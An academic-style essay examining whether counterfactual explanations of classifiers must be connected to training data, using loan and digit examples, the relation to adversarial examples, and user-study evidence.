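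Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that any explanation telling people what to change presupposes that the system is fair and robust, and places the burden of a bad decision on the person who received it. Connectedness to the training data does not lift that burden if the data reflect unfair treatment.

The premise that training data represent existing knowledge is much more convincing for an expert than for a loan applicant. A physician may recognise the patients in a medical dataset as the kind of cases that physicians understand. Alice, who is applying for a loan, has never seen the bank's records and has no particular reason to trust them.

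### Whether trust carries over along a path

In the one-dimensional bank, the counterfactual at −10 is connected to a successful applicant 10.2 away, with nobody in between, which seems very weak support for the counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues can reply that they never proposed connectedness as the only requirement. They treat data proximity as its complement, and the point at −10 fails that criterion.

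A counterfactual can meet both requirements, proximity and connectedness, through different training points. Suppose the bank's upper stretch of approvals ran from 1.1 to 20, instead of stopping at 1.3, and contained one successful applicant, at 15. The counterfactual at 1.1 would still be 0.12 from the successful applicant at 0.98, so its proximity ratio would still be 0.67. It would now be connected too, but only to the applicant at 15, who is 13.9 away. A strip of refusals separates it from the applicant at 0.98. A better combined test would measure the distance from *e* to the nearest training point connected to it.

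Laugel and colleagues describe the supporting examples as ones that the classifier gets right "for similar reasons", but a path along which the prediction stays the same doesn't show that the reasons are similar. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least $60,000 or savings of at least $100,000. Ben got his loan with an income of $20,000 and savings of $150,000. Alice's counterfactual has an income of $60,000 and savings of $5,000. Raising Ben's income to $60,000 and then lowering his savings to $5,000 turns his application into Alice's counterfactual, and the bank grants the loan at every stage. The two are therefore connected, even though Ben qualified only through his savings and Alice would qualify only through her income.

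Similarity of reasons weakens over many steps, even when each step is small. For example, the fact that people with large savings repay their loans is not evidence that people with good incomes do. This counts against the possible reply that the path passes through applications that meet both conditions, so that one reason gradually gives way to the other.

### Adversarial examples that pass the test

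The most damaging evidence against extending trust along a path comes from Laugel's own experiment with handwritten digits, in which all 1,000 altered images were connected to genuine images of the digit that the network mistook them for. Laugel made the alterations with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack. If *L* is the network's error on an image *x*, the attack produces

*x*′ = *x* + *η* · sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

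The gradient ∇*L* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The attack then moves every pixel a small step *η* in the direction that increases the error. Laugel limited the size of the change to 0.05.

Laugel checked only straight lines because the usual sampling procedure does not scale to images with 784 pixels. A straight line is a stricter test than a path of any shape, so the result is hard to attribute to a lenient test, apart from the gaps between sampled points. However, the result covers only one attack on one network.

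A path along which the network's prediction stays constant can lead from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Somewhere on the line from a genuine 9 to an altered 4, the picture stops looking like a 9 to a person, but the network still classifies it as a 9. A user who trusted the network about the genuine 9, and extended that trust along the line, would end up believing that a 4 is a 9. Laugel accepts that connectedness alone does not make a counterfactual a good explanation.

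Laugel also replies that the criterion was never meant to detect adversarial examples. This is a fair defence of the requirement, because bad cases can still satisfy a necessary condition. But it doesn't answer the objection to the premise about trust, which applies to any path along which the prediction stays constant, including those to the altered digits. The thesis raises the possibility of using connectedness to judge how far to trust a prediction, but describes the experiment as a sign that connectedness would not be enough alone.

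The criterion can separate good counterfactuals from bad ones only for classifiers that have unsupported regions, and the experiments on photographs suggest that image networks have few or none.

### How the two kinds of example relate

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and are distinguished by whether the changed features mean something to a person, as income does and a single pixel does not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which the methods for finding them are equivalent and derive upper limits on how far apart the methods' results can be.

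Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the definitions differ. Imagine a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct answer. We could still ask which 9 is closest to a given 3, so counterfactuals exist. But nothing can fool the classifier, so it has no adversarial examples. Freiesleben therefore proposes two definitions:

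- A counterfactual for *x* is a point *e* with *f*(*e*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for which *d*(*x*, *e*) is as small as possible.
- An adversarial example for *x* is a point *e* with *f*(*e*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *d*(*x*, *e*) < *ε* that the classifier gets wrong. Here *ε* is the largest change that the attacker will accept.

These definitions help to explain why connectedness doesn't detect adversarial examples. Whether *e* is adversarial depends on the true class of *e*, but connectedness compares a prediction with a recorded class only at the training point at the other end of the path. An altered 4 that the network classifies as a 9 is connected even though the prediction is wrong. An iris of the predicted species might also turn up inside the forest's isolated square, where the prediction would be right but unconnected. Some points have no true class because nothing like them could exist, so they cannot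 be adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, though they may well be connected.

Another objection to requiring connectedness follows from the first definition, under which a counterfactual is the closest point with a different prediction. If that point is unconnected, a method that returns a connected point farther away is not returning a counterfactual. Freiesleben worries that a more distant point may include changes that make no difference to the prediction. For example, if that point also differs from *x* in gender, the applicant may conclude that she was denied the loan because of her gender, even though the classifier ignores gender.

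Choosing the closest *connected* point largely avoids this. Suppose the classifier does not use some numerical feature. Moving that feature back to its original value never changes the prediction along the way, so the point stays in the same piece of the prediction region and gets closer to *x*. The closest connected point therefore leaves every such feature unchanged. It can still include changes that Alice needs to reach a supported piece but not to reverse the decision. If the bank reports these without comment, she will think she has to do more to reverse the decision than she does.

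### What makes a prediction an artifact

The claim that unconnected counterfactuals rest on artifacts has two readings. "Artifact" might mean a prediction with no path to a correctly classified training point. The claim is then true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on the further claim that artifacts make bad explanations. "Artifact" might instead mean a prediction that comes from the way the model was fitted and not from the data. This is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, but connectedness is poor evidence of what caused a prediction.

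The red square in the three-tree forest is unconnected, but removing either of the two red training points outside it would make the square disappear. So its prediction depends on training examples as directly as any of the forest's other predictions.

A prediction can also be connected to a training point that has almost no influence on it. The five-point support vector machine with the wide kernel predicts class A everywhere above about 1.5, so its prediction at 100 is connected to the class A training point at 2. At that distance, however, the training point contributes about 8 × exp(−0.1 × 98²), which is effectively zero, and the prediction comes from the constant *b*.

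Laugel can consistently answer that connectedness was never meant to identify the causes of a prediction, but must then drop the causal reading. On this view, an unconnected prediction lacks a certain kind of support from the training data, and may or may not be an accident of training.

### Truth about the model and truth about the world

A classifier's predictions in an unsupported region are still part of its behaviour. If the bank grants the loan at *e*, then Alice would have got the loan at *e*, whether or not any past applicant supports the prediction. If she returns with exactly those figures and the bank has not changed its classifier, she will get the loan, so it is too strong to call the explanation useless to her.

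Freiesleben distinguishes model-level explanations, which describe changes to the input that alter the classifier's output, from real-world-level explanations, which describe changes that alter what the classifier is meant to predict. A model-level explanation may be enough for Alice, because the classifier's output decides whether she gets the loan. But a physician wants a healthier patient, and a drug that moves the patient's readings into a "low risk" pocket may change the classifier's output without improving the patient's health.

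The medical example is persuasive, but it only partly supports requiring connectedness. Connectedness ensures that at least one recorded patient supports the prediction of low risk, whereas an unconnected region has no such patient. However, that patient may be very different from the one being treated, and the readings may be symptoms of the disease rather than its causes. To choose a treatment, the physician needs to know what it would do, which neither the classifier nor a path through its prediction region can show.

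Researchers on both sides of this dispute use the word "faithful". The work on C-CHVAE calls a counterfactual faithful if it is close and connected to the data, whereas *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) calls it faithful if it reflects what the model has learned. The method in the 2023 paper is designed to produce plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned plausible explanations. For one group of neural networks, the counterfactuals stayed very implausible, and the paper treats this as an apparently accurate reflection of those networks. A method that always found realistic counterfactuals could make a bad model look good.

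If a bank hides every counterfactual that is unconnected to the training data, its classifier will seem better supported by past cases than it is. If it presents an unconnected counterfactual without comment, an applicant may assume that people like that have received loans. Both omissions mislead, even though every statement the bank makes is true. The bank can avoid both by showing the counterfactual and adding that no past case supports it, but checking this requires access to the training data.

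Laugel's thesis comes fairly close to this view. It suggests that methods that can only query a model may be more useful for debugging it than for advising people, and that Local Risk Assessment can help by detecting unsupported regions. It also proposes training classifiers that don't form such regions, if that is possible without losing too much accuracy. This would move the requirement from the explanation to the classifier, where the problem starts.

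### Advice to the person affected

The value of connectedness depends on what the user wants to do with the explanation. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) distinguishes three aims. When the aim is to guide the person affected, every counterfactual must be both plausible (in line with real cases) and actionable (reachable by changing things that a person can change). Counterfactuals used to understand the system must all be plausible but need not be actionable, and those used to look for vulnerabilities need not be either.

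They do not discuss connectedness, and their conclusions about plausibility do not necessarily apply to it. The isolated iris square is plausible but unconnected, and the empty corner in the three-cluster example is connected but implausible. We therefore have to consider each aim separately.

For advice, the choice is often between a closer unconnected counterfactual and a more distant connected one. Let *V* be what the loan is worth to Alice, *k*_c and *k*_u the cost to her of reaching the connected and the unconnected point, and *p*_c and *p*_u the chance that the bank accepts her at each when she returns. The connected one is the better advice if

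(*p*_c − *p*_u) · *V* > *k*_c − *k*_u.

Suppose a loan is worth $20,000 to an applicant, and a connected point costs her $1,000 more to reach than an unconnected one. The connected point is worth the extra cost only if it raises her chance of getting the loan by more than five percentage points. If the bank keeps the same classifier, both points guarantee approval, so she should choose the cheaper one. If the bank retrains the classifier, nobody knows whether the difference in chances is large, small or zero.

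The inequality counts getting the loan as a success, but Alice may later be unable to repay it. Aiming for a region where no past applicant repaid is worrying, and this is probably the best reason for an adviser to prefer connected counterfactuals. But a connection to one distant borrower who did repay gives little reassurance. For advice, a lack of connectedness makes sense as a warning sign, considered alongside cost, data proximity and the predicted score, but connectedness is hard to defend as an absolute requirement.

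### Understanding the model

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim first at understanding. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old man a loan. He would have got it if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. He can act only on his debt and income, but age weighed most in the decision, so the explanation based on age is better. It also gives him grounds to challenge the bank.

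Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that an explanation may describe something impossible. If the training process let a model learn from combinations of features that cannot occur, an accurate explanation of the model may have to include them. By the same reasoning, it may have to include regions that the training data does not support. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues disagree about impossible cases because they think unrealistic counterfactuals would obscure real biases with noise. This is partly because the two groups are asking different questions. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues want to know how a system treats the people it is likely to be used on, while Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want to know what the model's decision depends on.

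Neither position supports a ban on unconnected counterfactuals. A plausible unconnected counterfactual shows how the model would treat a realistic applicant, which is what Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues want to find out. But Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give a reason to rank some unconnected counterfactuals low. They distinguish the core of an explanation from its periphery, and suggest looking for features that remain important across many people's counterfactuals. A tiny region that affects three applicants is peripheral, and learning only about that region reveals little about the classifier.

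But connectedness does not identify the most important counterfactuals. The ones about age and debt may both be connected to the training data, and then the criterion gives no reason to prefer either.

A strict requirement could also make it easier to choose explanations for the wrong reasons. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn of "explanation hacking", in which a company searches thousands of true counterfactuals for one that suits it. Requiring connectedness would leave fewer to choose from, but the test has adjustable settings, and a bank could increase *ε* until the counterfactual it preferred passed. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that developers register their assumptions and methods in advance, which in this case would include *ε* and the number of sampled points.

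### Finding faults

An unconnected counterfactual is useful to someone auditing a classifier because it shows the developers a region where they may want to collect data or change the model. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give the example of a security engineer who submits blank fields and invalid values to see what breaks. A method that returned only realistic cases would miss such failures, just as requiring connectedness would miss every region that the training data doesn't support.

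An auditor who looked only at unconnected counterfactuals would also miss many faults, including every one of Laugel's altered digits. Connectedness doesn't show which predictions are wrong, but it is useful for sorting faults into kinds that may need different fixes. A pocket in a forest may call for different trees, while an altered digit calls for a network that resists small changes.

Freiesleben observes that misclassified counterfactuals can be desirable for contesting a decision, because they expose mistakes. If a bank refuses Alice a loan and she can show that it would lend to a slightly different applicant for whom it has no supporting record, she has grounds to ask for a human review. A bank that showed only connected counterfactuals would withhold that evidence from her.

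### What user studies have tested

Laugel and colleagues justify the requirement partly by saying that connected counterfactuals are easier for people to understand and use. No published user study seems to have tested this claim. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* estimates that researchers have tested only about 7% of the more than 100 counterfactual methods on users.

The closest experiment is about proximity to training data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, asked people to feed imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants and work out which diet made the population grow. After every second round of the 12-round game, half the players saw the smallest changes that would have given better results, and the other half saw better choices taken from the training data. The researchers expected the players shown choices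 from the training data to learn more, but among the 74 people whose data they analysed, those shown the smallest changes had significantly larger populations in the last two rounds. The groups did not differ in how helpful they found the feedback.

This counts against restricting counterfactuals to real cases, at least for beginners, but it is weak evidence about connectedness. The model was a single decision tree, which normally has no unsupported regions, so both groups probably saw connected counterfactuals. The players also knew nothing about the aliens beforehand, so the training data did not represent knowledge they trusted, and a physician might react differently.

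Studies of which counterfactuals people prefer have not included connectedness. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility, coherence and trust. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a study with 43 people and a measure that weights each change by how hard the user would find it. The measure predicted which counterfactual people preferred with 84% accuracy, much higher than plain distance achieved. An exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found no general preference for more plausible or more actionable explanations.

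*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compares 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals with seven computed measures. Average distance to the nearest training examples had almost no correlation with people's overall ratings. Only one measure had a significant correlation across all the counterfactuals (about 0.31). It compares the distance to training examples of the predicted class with the distance to examples of other classes. Someone could also compare connectedness with the ratings, since the classifier was XGBoost, which often forms unsupported regions. But 30 of the 85 counterfactuals came from mushroom data, which consist of categories such as cap colour and odour, and connectedness has no proper definition for such data.

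People may care less about keeping changes small than most methods assume. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* found that people asked to produce their own counterfactual images made large edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. If the same held for loan applications, users might not mind the extra distance that a connected counterfactual sometimes requires.

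A label such as "justified" could also do harm. *Features of Explainability* (2022) warns that counterfactual explanations may make people more confident in a system without teaching them how it works. The label might have the same effect, and users could not tell that the altered digits qualify for it too.

An experiment on the value of connectedness could show one group connected counterfactuals and another group unconnected ones, matched for distance and data proximity, and then ask both groups to predict the classifier's decisions on new cases. This would be more informative than asking people to rate the counterfactuals, because each explanation is a list of changes that looks the same whether or not the counterfactual is connected. A second version could ask experts to judge the true class of the new cases, since people might learn to predict a classifier well and still learn something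 false about the world.
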